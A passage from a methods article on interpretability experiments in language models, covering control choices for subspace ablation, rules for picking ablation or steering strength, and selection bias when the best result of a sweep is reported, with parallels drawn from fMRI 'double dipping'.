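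The model's width helps explain why the random subspaces did so much harm. In a d-dimensional space, a random k-dimensional subspace contains, on average, k/d of any vector's squared length. With k = 8 and d = 64, that is 12.5% of the squared length of every representation the model uses, including those that identify the type of bracket. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, eight random directions would contain only 0.2%. A control that badly damages a narrow model can therefore be almost harmless in a wide one.

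At k = 64, both ablations remove the entire residual stream, so comparing them is meaningless. The damage from random subspaces also varied widely at smaller values of k. At k = 8, Sharma and colleagues report an average of 48.5 points, with a spread of ±25.8. A single random subspace could make the control look mild or severe, so a researcher needs several at every setting in the sweep.

### Are random directions too weak a control?

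The usual objection to random controls in wide models is that ablating random directions has too little effect. Activations vary mostly along a small fraction of the available directions, and a random direction overlaps little with these. Beating a random control may then show only that activations vary a lot along the target directions, not that those directions are specific to the concept.

Punglia and colleagues provide evidence for this objection. They measured how much of the difference between translations of the same mathematics problem lay inside a given subspace. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, 100 directions fitted to these differences contained 74.0% of it, and 100 random directions contained 2.8%. That 2.8% is the share expected by chance, because the model has 3,584 dimensions.

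They then added a stronger control, the ten directions along which the activations varied most, which they found without using language labels. They trained a classifier to identify the language from unedited activations and tested it on edited ones. It chose among eleven languages, so chance was about 9%, and its accuracy before any removal was 100% in all four models.

| Model | Accuracy after removing ten language directions | Accuracy after removing ten high-variance directions | Accuracy after removing ten random directions |
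|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 29.1% | 100% |

The language subspace looks highly specific in three of the models when compared with random directions. But ablating it damages the classifier barely more than ablating high-variance directions in Qwen2.5-7B, and less in Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, so the conclusion depends on the choice of control. This test measures whether a fixed classifier still works, not whether the model's answers change.

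A variance-matched control removes the same share of the activations' variance as the target. One method is to draw random directions in proportion to how much the activations vary along them, and keep only sets that remove nearly the same variance as the target. This also keeps k, the number of ablated directions, the same, which adding more random directions would not do. If four target directions remove 5% of the variance in a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random subspace would need about 205 directions to remove as much.

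High-variance directions have the opposite weakness, because they may contain the concept itself. Language is probably one of the largest sources of variation in activations from eleven languages, so Punglia and colleagues' control may have removed much of the same information as their target ablation. Similar effects could mean that the language subspace has no special role, or that both ablations removed language information. Making the control directions perpendicular to the target subspace reduces this overlap. But if one target direction carries 40% of the variance and the next largest carries 10%, no single perpendicular direction can match the target's variance.

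Under zero ablation, a control direction with the same variance as the component can also change the activations by a different amount. In the earlier example, the component's average square was ten times its variance, so ablating a control with the same variance and an average of zero would change the activations by only a tenth as much, in squared length. Mean ablation avoids this mismatch, so it suits this comparison better.

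A random control is still useful because it takes little compute and is easy to reproduce. If a targeted ablation in a wide model has no larger effect than the random control, that is strong evidence against specificity. A larger effect is only weak evidence for specificity, so showing that a model depends on a particular concept requires a control that removes a similar amount from directions the model uses.

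### Measuring general damage

These controls don't measure what else the model can no longer do, so the researcher also needs tests that should not depend on the concept, such as Gurnee and colleagues' check of next-token predictions on ordinary text. For the experience results, they also had the models write short stories, which a second model graded for quality. The ablation reduced quality only modestly, while the stories used less experiential language, so the models had not simply lost the ability to write.

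Measuring general damage can reveal a difference that the target measure misses. In *JLence*'s test on Gemma-2-9b, removing the lens subspace and removing a random subspace had almost the same effect on reasoning. On the more automatic tasks, removing the random subspace did more than twice as much harm, and this is the evidence that the lens subspace is at all selective.

A second measure matters just as much when an intervention seems to improve the model. Punglia and colleagues' most accurate setting raised accuracy by almost three points, but the share of answers in the language of the question, as the task required, fell from 99.82% to 80.58%. Of the 37 configurations, 12 beat the unedited model on accuracy, but only three did so on joint accuracy, the stricter score described earlier. The single-direction setting with the best joint accuracy kept 99.31% of answers in the right language.

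These interventions scaled the reference schedule described earlier, which combines partial removal with amplification, so the results cannot show what full removal would do. The "doses" of 0.5 and 1 for the two settings are multiples of that schedule's strength, not values of λ.

The researchers also reproduced the gain without editing activations. They kept each question in its original language but gave the worked examples and the answer cue in Chinese. Across nine languages other than English and Chinese, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 3.42 points and lowered the share of answers in the right language by 95.45 points. Giving the examples and cue in English raised accuracy by 1.78 points and lowered that share by 64.71 points. The gain from the activation edit may therefore come from moving the model into a language in which it reasons better, rather than from improving the reasoning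 itself.

Accuracy can improve without the loss of the original language. With English examples and an explicit instruction to answer in the language of the question, GLM-Z1-9B scored 74.62%, compared with 70.76% for the original prompt. The share of answers in the right language also rose, from 94.53% to 97.02%.

Response length is another possible source of error. Punglia and colleagues cut off responses at 512 tokens, and the unedited model reached that limit in 78.8% of its Telugu answers and 36.8% of its Bengali ones. Text in these languages usually takes more tokens than the same text in English, so switching to English could raise the score just by letting the model finish. In 112 of the 407 combinations of configuration and language, the share of cut-off responses changed by more than five percentage points. Joint accuracy can reveal a change of language, but it can't show whether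 a score rose because the model reasoned better or because more of its responses fit within the limit.

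## How the effect changes with strength, and how one setting is chosen

A plot of effect size against ablation strength shows how the model responds as the researcher removes more. Researchers still usually report the effect at one setting, and its size depends heavily on how they choose that setting. In the invented sweep below, five plausible rules for choosing it give effects ranging from 6 to 52 percentage points.

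### Shapes of the curve

Sometimes the effect stays small as ablation strength increases, then grows sharply. When Sharma and colleagues ablated the distance subspace in their bracket-matching model, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when they removed eight directions and by 31.6 points when they removed sixteen. This may mean that the model stores the same information in several directions, so it can still work after losing a few of them.

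A threshold can also appear because accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. Suppose the log-probability of the correct answer is 2 higher than that of its nearest rival, and every increase of 0.25 in λ cuts this lead by 0.6. The lead shrinks to 1.4, 0.8 and 0.2, but the answer changes only at λ = 1, when the lead reaches −0.4. Plotting log-probability next to accuracy helps to separate this explanation from redundant storage, which would keep both curves flat at first.

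Other curves rise and then level off. A curve may level off because the researcher has removed everything the model was using, or just because the score is already near its minimum. The second explanation applies to one of Jiang's small networks, while the curves for three others keep rising. The table gives the percentage of above-chance accuracy that each network lost, first with 32 directions removed and then with every direction the repeated probing found (about 66 for Mamba-2 and 100 for the others). The Dyck task is to track how deeply a string of brackets is nested. LSTM and Mamba-2 carry a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

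| Task and network | Probe directions, k = 32 | Random directions, k = 32 | Probe directions, full set | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (odd or even), Mamba-2 | 97.5% | 0.0% | 97.2% | 0.0% |
| Permutations, LSTM | 28.8% | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.0% |
| Dyck, transformer | 82.9% | 3.8% | 93.2% | 58.6% |
| Dyck, LSTM | 57.1% | 28.1% | 85.7% | 63.1% |

Mamba-2 had almost no accuracy left to lose after 32 directions were removed, so its plateau is weak evidence about the remaining 34. The LSTM on permutations lost much more accuracy when the full set was removed, while removing random directions still had no effect on its accuracy. This suggests that the LSTM spread the information over many directions. On Dyck, removing random directions also became much more harmful, so part of the increased effect is probably general damage.

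If the effect rises steadily with strength, there is no obvious strength at which to stop. The best evidence for a steady rise comes from steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness and taking the initiative. Within the range of strengths that kept the text intact, the relationship between strength and effect departed only slightly from a straight line.

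An average curve can look smoother than the individual curves behind it. Jiang trained each small network four times. With 32 directions removed, Mamba lost an average of 37% of its accuracy above chance on Parity, with a standard deviation of 46 points. A spread that wide means at least one network lost most of that accuracy while others lost little. A gradual average curve could therefore combine several abrupt ones, and the same can happen when averaging over prompts.

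### Why a peak may mark the onset of general damage

An effect can also rise and then fall as strength increases, usually when the measure requires something a damaged model cannot do. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied questions where a passage contradicts what the model learned in training. They steered three models towards the passage and counted how many answers changed to match it. As the strength increased, the count rose and then fell, with roughly a single peak. The researchers suggest that very strong steering impairs the model's ability to respond normally. Other concept-steering experiments have produced similar inverted-U curves.

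A simple model shows why such a peak is a warning sign. Let g be the share of coherent answers that show the intended behaviour, and c the share of all answers that are coherent. The measured score is g × c.

| Strength | g | c | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| 3 | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| 4 | 90% | 40% | 36% |

The score is highest at strength 2, where one answer in twenty is already incoherent. While g is still rising, the product can fall only if c is falling, so in this model any smooth curve peaks after coherence has begun to fall. A peak can have other causes, such as a scale above λ = 1 that reverses the direction instead of removing it, but the researcher should check coherence at the peak first.

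Ablation experiments more often measure a loss of accuracy. Incoherent answers count as wrong, so general damage to the model adds to the measured effect, and the raw curve may never turn down. A peak appears only after subtracting the control's accuracy loss. For the transformer on Dyck, ablating probe directions lowered accuracy by 79.1 points more than ablating random directions at k = 32, but by only 34.6 points more at k = 100, even though the raw accuracy loss was larger at k = 100.

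### One sweep, several answers

Suppose a model answers 85% of 200 four-option questions correctly. A researcher removes between 1 and 32 directions at λ = 1 from one band of layers. The control removes the same number of other directions that the model uses, matched for the size of the change. General damage is the fall in accuracy on an unrelated test. The last column gives the accuracy of a new probe trained on the edited activations to detect the concept, where guessing would give 50%.

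| k | Target drop (points) | Control drop (points) | Target minus control | General damage (points) | New probe's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 99% |
| 4 | 26 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 96% |
| 8 | 29 | 2 | 27 | 2 | 88% |
| 16 | 35 | 7 | 28 | 6 | 71% |
| 32 | 52 | 30 | 22 | 25 | 51% |

Six ways of reporting this sweep give the following results:

| Rule | Setting | Target drop (points) |
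|---|---|---|
| Largest effect | k = 32 | 52 |
| Largest effect over the control | k = 16 | 35 |
| Largest effect with general damage of at most 3 points | k = 8 | 29 |
| Smallest k within one standard error of the best target minus control | k = 4 | 26 |
| Fixed in advance, from a study of a smaller model | k = 2 | 6 |
| No choice | All | 1 to 52 |

Taking the largest effect makes sense for testing whether any setting can change the behaviour at all, but it is a poor measure of how much the model depends on the concept. More than half of the 52-point drop also occurs under the control, and a grid up to k = 64 would probably give a larger drop. When every effect is noisy, the largest is also likely to be high partly by chance.

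Subtracting the control accounts for damage that any edit of that size would cause, and some steering researchers choose a strength this way on a separate tuning split. But the result depends on the choice of control. If the researcher had used random directions in a wide model and they had caused no damage, the rule would have selected k = 32 again. The rule is also sensitive to small differences. The gap between k = 8 and k = 16 is one point, or two questions out of 200, while general damage rises from 2 points to 6.

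### Capping general damage

With a cap, the researcher rules out settings that harm the model too much, then picks the one with the largest effect from the rest. This works well when the researcher can say beforehand how much harm is acceptable. Ong and colleagues set such a cap before they measured any side effects, by finding the widest range of steering strengths that did not make the text degenerate.

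Zhang and colleagues considered side effects less formally. In some settings they rejected the strength that changed the most answers because it did worse on their side-effect checks. In describing the search, they do not say which settings these were or how large a loss ruled out a strength, so readers cannot tell how much of the effect they gave up. On questions where the passage agreed with the model's own knowledge, accuracy was at least 95% with the strengths they chose and at least 99% without steering.

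Whether a setting passes can depend on which damage test is used. One setting left Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU (exam questions) at 64.1% but lowered its score on GSM8K (mathematics) from 38.2% to 33.0%. If the largest allowed drop were three points, this setting would pass on MMLU and fail on GSM8K. A single test also leaves many other behaviours unchecked. Ong and colleagues scored 67 behaviours and found that steering one of them significantly changed roughly 22 to 33 of the others.

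A cap applies only to the layers and token positions where the researcher measured the damage. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that steers along many more directions. The earlier method left Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score almost unchanged, at 68.9%, when it was applied only at the last token of the prompt. When it was applied at every token, the score fell to 23.0%, which is no better than guessing.

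The researcher also has to choose the cap. In the invented sweep, a cap of 1 point gives an effect of 26 points and a cap of 6 points gives 35, so a researcher who sets the cap after seeing the table is partly choosing the result.

### Preferring the weaker setting

The one-standard-error rule comes from statistics, where researchers use it to choose the simplest model that performs about as well as the best one. The standard error is how much a result would typically vary from one sample of questions to another. Suppose the 28-point difference at k = 16 has a standard error of 4 points. Every setting with a difference of at least 24 points then counts as tied with k = 16, and the researcher reports the smallest of these settings, k = 4.

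This rule works well when the effect levels off as ablation strength increases. Going from 4 to 16 directions adds only three points to the difference from the control, but raises general damage from 1 point to 6. The rule also makes researchers less likely to read meaning into small differences between neighbouring settings.

A weakness of this rule is that the chosen setting depends on the number of questions. With 2,000 questions instead of 200, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the same results would give k = 8. The researcher also has to define "best". If it means the largest raw drop, the rule gives k = 32, because no other setting comes within 4 points of that setting's drop of 52. The rule favours smaller edits by design, so it doesn't suit a study of how much the model could lose in total.

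### Fixing the setting in advance, or reporting the whole curve

If a researcher fixes the setting before running the sweep, the results cannot influence the choice, so the estimate has no selection bias. However, the setting may be badly chosen. In the example, k = 2 gives a drop of 6 points, which looks like weak dependence, but ablating two more directions would have increased the drop to 26. Wang and Reid's swap experiments showed that settings from another model are a particularly uncertain guide.

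One compromise is to choose the setting from the control runs alone. In the example, the researcher could take the largest k at which the score drops by no more than 2 points in the control runs, k = 8, and only then look at the target results. Jiang compares networks at a shared k = 32 partly because the damage from random ablation on Dyck starts to increase above that value.

Reporting the whole curve avoids having to choose one setting and lets readers see a threshold or where damage begins. It works best when the sweep varies only one or two parameters, because a sweep over k, λ, layers and positions produces too many curves to take in. Reporting full curves also makes models harder to compare, and readers may still quote only the peak.

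Instead of choosing one strength, Ong and colleagues tested five, evenly spaced across each behaviour's usable range. They generated four answers per prompt at each strength and fitted a straight line to the scores. They reported the effect as the line's slope multiplied by the width of the range. When they repeated the analysis on two separate halves of the prompts, the two sets of effects had rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.86. They compared effects only within a model because the usable ranges differed between models.

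A line is a good summary only if the response is close to straight. In the invented sweep, a line fitted to the target drop from k = 1 to k = 8 rises by 10.4 points each time k doubles, or about 31 points in total. The actual rise is 28 points, and 20 of them come between k = 2 and k = 4, so the slope would not show the threshold.

### Choosing k by erasure

Another way to set k is to test whether the information is gone, without looking at the model's behaviour. The researcher removes probe directions one at a time, as Jiang did in his small networks, until no new linear probe beats chance. The researcher sets k to the number of directions removed before running the model without them and measuring the effect. In the invented sweep, this gives k = 32, where the new probe's accuracy is 51%.

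The method is called iterative nullspace projection, or amnesic probing when combined with a behavioural test. Jiang argues that something like it is necessary because removing a single probe direction usually leaves the information in place. Suppose an activation stores a value y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover y from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if it also uses the first entry, even though the information is still there, and doesn't change if it uses the second.

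After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within two percentage points of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 small networks. On Dyck, removing one direction reduced the transformer's accuracy above chance by close to a third, although a new probe could still read the nesting depth perfectly. On Parity, the single-direction losses are at most 4.9% in the main text, but an appendix gives 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. The size of the Parity losses is therefore uncertain, but the result for new probes does not depend on it.

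A null result at k = 1 is also hard to trust because the probe may have found a direction along which the activations hardly vary. In Mamba-130M, a pretrained model that Jiang fine-tuned on Parity, the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one, and removing it reduced performance by 0.02%. Jiang does not interpret single-direction results unless the direction carries at least three times the variance of a random one.

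Erasing a whole subspace gave a very different result. On Parity, Mamba-130M lost 89% of its accuracy above chance, and Pythia-160M, a small pretrained transformer, lost 71%. Removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by 1.3% and 2.4%, respectively. These results are good evidence that both models rely on something in the erased subspaces. Jiang did not choose k by looking for a large effect.

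The rule becomes hard to apply in wider models. Both pretrained models have 768 dimensions, and Jiang stopped after removing 256 directions. By then, new probes had fallen to chance in only 4 of the 16 fine-tuned networks. On Parity, where chance is 50%, they still averaged 54% in Pythia and 64% in Mamba. Jiang therefore treats the measured losses as lower bounds on the effect of complete erasure. Removing a third of the residual stream is also no longer a sparse ablation. On Dyck, removing 256 random directions reduced Pythia's above-chance accuracy by 42%, compared with 92% for the probe directions.

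Each combination had only four training runs, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 points for Pythia on Parity. In one run of the small Mamba network, the probe's accuracy fell to 51.4% after 23 directions were removed, but the network lost no accuracy. The directions were removed after the last of its four layers, where only normalisation and the output layer should remain. The edited activations must therefore still have contained the answer in a form that the linear probe did not detect.

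Whether a probe's accuracy falls to chance also depends on how well the researcher fits the probe. When Jiang tested different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, one poor choice lowered a probe's accuracy from 97.8% to 41.8% on the same activations. With a probe that weak, the procedure could stop long before it had removed the information.

### Choosing the layer

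Probe accuracy is an even less reliable guide to which layer to ablate. When Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M on Dyck, a probe predicted nesting depth best at the last layer, but removing its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 points. Ablating four layers earlier lowered it by 46.3 points. In Pythia-160M, the probe was also most accurate at the last layer, while the largest loss, 30.2 points, came four layers earlier. Each ablation removed only one direction, so these results show where the model is sensitive to that loss, not where it depends on the information.

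Another problem is that several layers can tie for the highest probe accuracy. On Dyck, the small networks' probes scored 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so the choice of "best" layer was arbitrary. In the small Mamba networks, ablating at one tied layer gave a loss of 12 to 14%, while ablating at the other gave none. Jiang settles ties by taking the earliest layer within half a point of the highest probe accuracy. This makes the choice reproducible, but an equally accurate layer could still give a different effect.

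### A strength chosen once and reused

Cui and colleagues used a clearly stated rule to choose the strength of their weight edits. They tested ablation, steering and swapping on 21 models with ten factual concepts. For each combination of model, operation and group of weight matrices, they edited 0.2% of the weight columns at strengths of 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8. For each concept, they recorded whether the probabilities of the answer's first token and of the full answer moved in the intended direction. They then chose the strength with the best average over the ten concepts, taking the smaller strength in a tie. Each average came from only twenty yes-or-no outcomes, so ties were probably common, and the tie-break may have decided many of the choices.

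In ablation, half of these strengths reverse the component instead of removing it, and a strength of 8 leaves it reversed at seven times its original size. Several of the printed ablation examples use strengths of 2 or more, so the results do not measure removal alone.

They then used each chosen strength at all eight edit sizes, from 0.05% to 5% of the columns. Reusing one strength prevents them from picking a favourable value for each size, but a strength that suits 0.2% of the columns may be too large for 5%. When they edited all the groups of matrices together, steering worked best at 0.1 to 0.2%, close to the size at which they had tuned it. Ablation and swapping worked best at 5%, so using a strength tuned at a different size did not always make the results worse.

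Cui and colleagues used the same ten concepts to choose the strength and to report results. Their main result used a different measure: whether the generated text dropped the original answer or, for steering and swapping, gave the new one. This makes the result less dependent on the selection, but not independent of it, because a strength that lowers an answer's probability also makes the answer less likely to appear in the text. They also report peak success rates across the eight edit sizes, such as 61 of 66 cases for ablation, which adds a second selection on the same concepts.

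Averaged over all operations and edit sizes, the targeted edits succeeded in 30.8% of cases, compared with 3.1% for a single draw of random edits of the same size. The random edits used the strength that worked best for the targeted edits, so only the targeted edits benefited from the choice of strength. Choosing among six strengths probably explains only a small part of the gap, but measuring how much would require testing on concepts that weren't used to choose the strength.

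## Why the best result of a sweep is too large on the data that chose it

The largest effect measured in a sweep is usually partly due to chance. A setting can rank first because it removes more of what the model needs, or because its measured effect happened to be unusually large on the prompts tested. The part due to chance disappears on new prompts. Selection bias is the average amount by which the largest measured effect exceeds the true effect at the chosen setting. With 100 prompts and a grid of ordinary size, this bias can reach 8 to 11 percentage points even if no setting has any effect.

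### How noise becomes bias

Each measured effect is the sum of a true effect and noise. For setting j, this is

xⱼ = θⱼ + eⱼ

The true effect θⱼ is the setting's average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind. The noise eⱼ comes from the particular prompts in the test and from any randomness in sampling the model's answers. Results are noisy even when the model always chooses its most likely token, because another 100 prompts would give a different average. The noise averages zero, so the measured effect is correct on average for a setting the researcher fixed in advance.

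The largest measured effect in a sweep is too large on average, because taking the maximum favours settings whose measurements were raised by noise. Suppose two settings both have a true effect of 10 points, and noise independently raises or lowers each measurement by 5 points with equal probability. The four equally likely results are (15, 15), (15, 5), (5, 15) and (5, 5). The larger value is 15 in three cases and 5 in one, so it averages 12.5. The true effect is 10, so the selection bias is 2.5 points, even though each measurement is unbiased on its own.

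The same holds when the true effects differ. If J is the setting with the largest measured effect, then

E[x_J] ≥ max θⱼ ≥ E[θ_J]

where E means the average over repeated experiments. The first inequality holds because the largest measured effect is never smaller than the measured effect at the truly best setting. The second holds because no setting has a larger true effect than the best one. Noise therefore does two kinds of harm. It makes the researcher report more than the best setting achieves on average, and it sometimes leads to a setting that is weaker than the best. The selection bias is the sum of the two gaps, and it is zero only if noise never leads to a worse setting. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same problem in decision analysis, where people choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed on average.

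### The size of the bias

For a given amount of noise, the bias is largest when all the settings have the same true effect, because noise alone then decides which one wins. If there are m such settings, and their noise is independent and normally distributed with standard error s, the bias is

s × E[max(Z₁, …, Zₘ)]

where each Z is a standard normal variable, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

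This expected maximum has a simple upper bound. Call the maximum M and take any positive number t. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials, so exp(t·E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)]. The right-hand side is at most the sum of E[exp(tZⱼ)] over all m variables, which is m·exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln m)/t + t/2. This is smallest at t = √(2 ln m), so

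bias ≤ s√(2 ln m)

The derivation doesn't require the noise to be independent across settings, so the bound also holds when the noise is correlated. It also holds when the true effects differ, because the noise at the chosen setting can't exceed the largest noise in the grid.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 prompts and the effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 from prompt to prompt. This would happen if the ablation turned one answer in eight from right to wrong and one in eight from wrong to right, so that the true effect was zero. The standard error of the mean effect is 0.5/√100 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The table gives the bias in percentage points when every setting has the same true effect.

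| Settings (m) | Expected maximum | Bias, independent noise | Bias, correlation 0.8 | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 1.27 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 8.1 | 3.6 | 11.1 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 10.8 | 4.8 | 13.6 |
| 288 | 2.86 | 14.3 | 6.4 | 16.8 |

The bias grows slowly with the number of settings. Cutting a grid from 40 settings to 12 reduces the bias by less than 3 points, while quadrupling the number of prompts halves every figure in the last three columns. The count m should include every option whose results influenced the choice, such as a band of layers that the researcher dropped after a quick look or a second way of scoring the answers.

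The correlated column is usually closer to real sweeps, because researchers run the same prompts at every setting. A prompt that the ablation disrupts at λ = 0.75 will probably fail at λ = 1 too. If the noise in every pair of settings has correlation ρ, it splits into a part that all settings share, with variance ρs², and a part specific to each setting, with variance (1 − ρ)s². The shared part raises or lowers every result equally, so it doesn't affect which setting wins. Only the specific part causes selection bias, so the bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent noise. At ρ = 0.8 this factor is about 0.45, and the bias for 12 settings falls from 8.1 to 3.6 points.

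The shared noise still makes the reported effect uncertain, with a standard error of 4.5 points in this example, but it is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. A researcher can estimate the correlations from the results for individual prompts. The correlations will probably be high between neighbouring values of λ and lower between distant bands of layers, so the bias for a whole sweep is likely to lie between the two columns.

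### When the bias nearly disappears

If one setting is clearly better than the others, noise rarely changes the choice. For two settings whose true effects differ by Δ, the bias is

τ × φ(Δ/τ)

where τ is the standard error of the difference between the two measured effects and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With independent noise and a standard error of 5 points for each setting, τ is 7.1 points. The bias is then 2.8 points when the settings tie, 2.2 when they differ by 5 points, 1.0 when they differ by 10, and 0.05 when they differ by 20. Smith and Winkler (2007) found the same pattern in simulations. They had to correct the numbers in their original paper because of a programming error, but the expected disappointment still shrank as the true values moved further apart.

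In the previous section's invented sweep, removing 32 directions lowered accuracy by 52 points, 17 more than removing 16 did. With 200 questions, each drop has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so if the true gap is close to 17 points, the selection bias is below 0.1 point. New prompts should therefore give a similar drop, including any part of it caused by general damage to the model.

The difference from the control is more prone to selection bias. It was 25, 27 and 28 points at k = 4, 8 and 16, each with a standard error of about 4 points. If the three true differences were equal and their noise independent, choosing the largest measured difference would overstate the true one by about 3.4 points on average.

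More prompts reduce the bias even when the settings tie. With 10,000 prompts instead of 100, the standard error in the earlier example falls to half a point, and the bias for 12 independent settings falls to 0.8 points. Few ablation studies can generate that many answers at every setting, but measures that need only one pass through the model, such as log-probability, take much less compute.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

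Neuroscientists prominently debated this problem in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity in tens of thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. Researchers often picked the voxels that showed an effect, then measured its size on the same scans. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this circular analysis, or "double dipping". They examined 134 fMRI papers from five leading journals and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%). They did not conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the distortion may be small and a paper's main claim may not depend on it.

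Kriegeskorte and colleagues measured how large the distortion could get, using scans of people who judged either whether a pictured object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers selected voxels using all the scans, and only then divided the scans into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier identified both the task and the type of object with more than 90% accuracy. The same procedure was equally accurate on random numbers, where the correct figure was 50%. When they instead selected the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the real scans fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object, which was still significant. The circular analysis gave no way to tell which of the two findings was real. Dividing the data helps only if the researcher does it before making the selection.

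Selecting data by one comparison can also distort other comparisons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and did not respond to condition D. They selected voxels by the difference between A and D, then tested A against B in those voxels. The test found a false difference at the 5% level in 20 of 100 runs, because voxels whose response to A was raised by noise were more likely to be selected.

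An ablation sweep can have the same problem if the researcher uses the control runs to choose the setting. Settings where the control did little harm by chance are more likely to be chosen, so the control's damage looks too small and the difference between target and control looks too large. Rerunning the control on new prompts after choosing the setting avoids this.

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues surveyed researchers about their methods. In 28 of the 53 articles for which they obtained answers, researchers had selected voxels by their correlation with a behavioural score and then reported the correlation in those same voxels, which inflates it. To illustrate the error, they compared temperatures on an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks and other assets over ten trading days, and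 obtained a correlation of −0.87 by averaging only the strongest correlations. They point out that the inflation is worse when researchers report only the voxel with the highest correlation, which is equivalent to reporting the peak effect of a sweep.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, consider Vul and colleagues' argument overstated and note that neuroimaging researchers already knew they had to account for multiple tests. But a correction for multiple tests addresses whether an effect exists and doesn't change its estimated size. Vul and colleagues argue that readers treat a correlation as a measure of effect size, and readers of an ablation study are likely to treat a drop of 12 percentage points the same way.

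Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agrees that the correlations were inflated but attributes this mainly to small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. His explanation applies even to an ablation tested at a single setting. Suppose the true effect is 5 points, the standard error is also 5, and the researcher reports only effects of at least 15 points. About 2% of experiments would pass, and their estimates would average 17 points. A stricter threshold therefore makes false positives rarer but can make the estimates that pass more exaggerated.

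### Overfitting the choice of setting

Machine-learning researchers meet the same problem when they tune a model's settings on a limited set of examples. In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) distinguish between two effects of noise, which can lead to a setting that performs worse on new data and also makes the chosen setting's score too high. They mainly study cross-validation, which involves repeatedly training a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest, but they think the results apply to any criterion that a researcher optimises over a finite sample.

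Cawley and Talbot also find that low variance in the selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias. In an ablation sweep, a grader that marks every setting 2 points too high doesn't change which setting wins, but random errors of 5 points at each setting can change the choice and inflate the winner's score, even if they average to zero. Log-probability may therefore be a better criterion than accuracy for choosing a setting, if it ranks the settings more consistently across samples of prompts.

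### Comparing conditions at their best strengths

In a concept injection experiment, Gurnee and colleagues added a concept's vector to a model's activations, then asked the model about its internal state. They used the maximum of a sweep. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as an application of steering, but the selection problem is the same as for ablation.

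In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. They injected lens vectors during the user's message, and the model named the injected concept in most trials. When they injected the vector for "lightning", the model produced the word at the point in its answer where it named the thought, but not earlier.

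They then compared lens vectors with two parts of a more conventional concept vector made by averaging activations. One part was the combination of 16 lens vectors that best matched the concept vector, and it typically contained only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The other part was the remainder. They rescaled the injections to the same size, tried a range of strengths, and plotted each condition's maximum effect with its best strength marked. The lens-vector part produced a report of the concept nearly as often as the pure lens vectors did. The remainder produced few reports, even at strengths several times larger.

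At one shared strength, the remainder might have appeared ineffective only because a strength that suited the lens vectors was too weak for it. Because the researchers compared each condition at its own best strength, they can rule out this explanation over the range they tested. Marking the best strengths also lets readers see whether a condition needed an unusually large injection.

However, taking the maximum inflates every bar, and not necessarily by the same amount. A condition with several similar strengths near its peak gains more from selection than one with a single clear peak. Noise also depends on the success rate. With 100 trials, the standard error is 5 points at a rate of 50% and about 2 points at a rate of 4%. If the researchers had tried ten strengths with 100 trials at each, selection could have added at most about 11 points to a bar. That is too little to explain the contrast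 between conditions with reports in most trials and conditions with reports in few, but it could change the order of two conditions with similar bars.

The upward bias strengthens one of the experiment's negative results. When the researchers injected the remainder again while holding the related lens-vector components at their original values, its effect fell almost to zero. Because selection inflates the best result of a sweep, a best result near zero suggests that no strength in the sweep worked well.

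The comparison between the two parts does not measure how well an arbitrary vector would do at its own best strength. It also does not give an unbiased estimate of how often the model reports a concept. An unbiased estimate would require testing the chosen strengths on new concepts.

### Giving the control the same sweep

A comparison is much less fair if only the target is swept. Suppose neither the target nor the random directions have any effect, and the researcher tests the target at 12 settings with independent noise and a standard error of 5 points. The target's best result averages 8.1 points. If the researcher then runs the random control only at that setting, its result averages zero because it wasn't selected for being large, so the ablation appears to have a specific effect of about 8 points.

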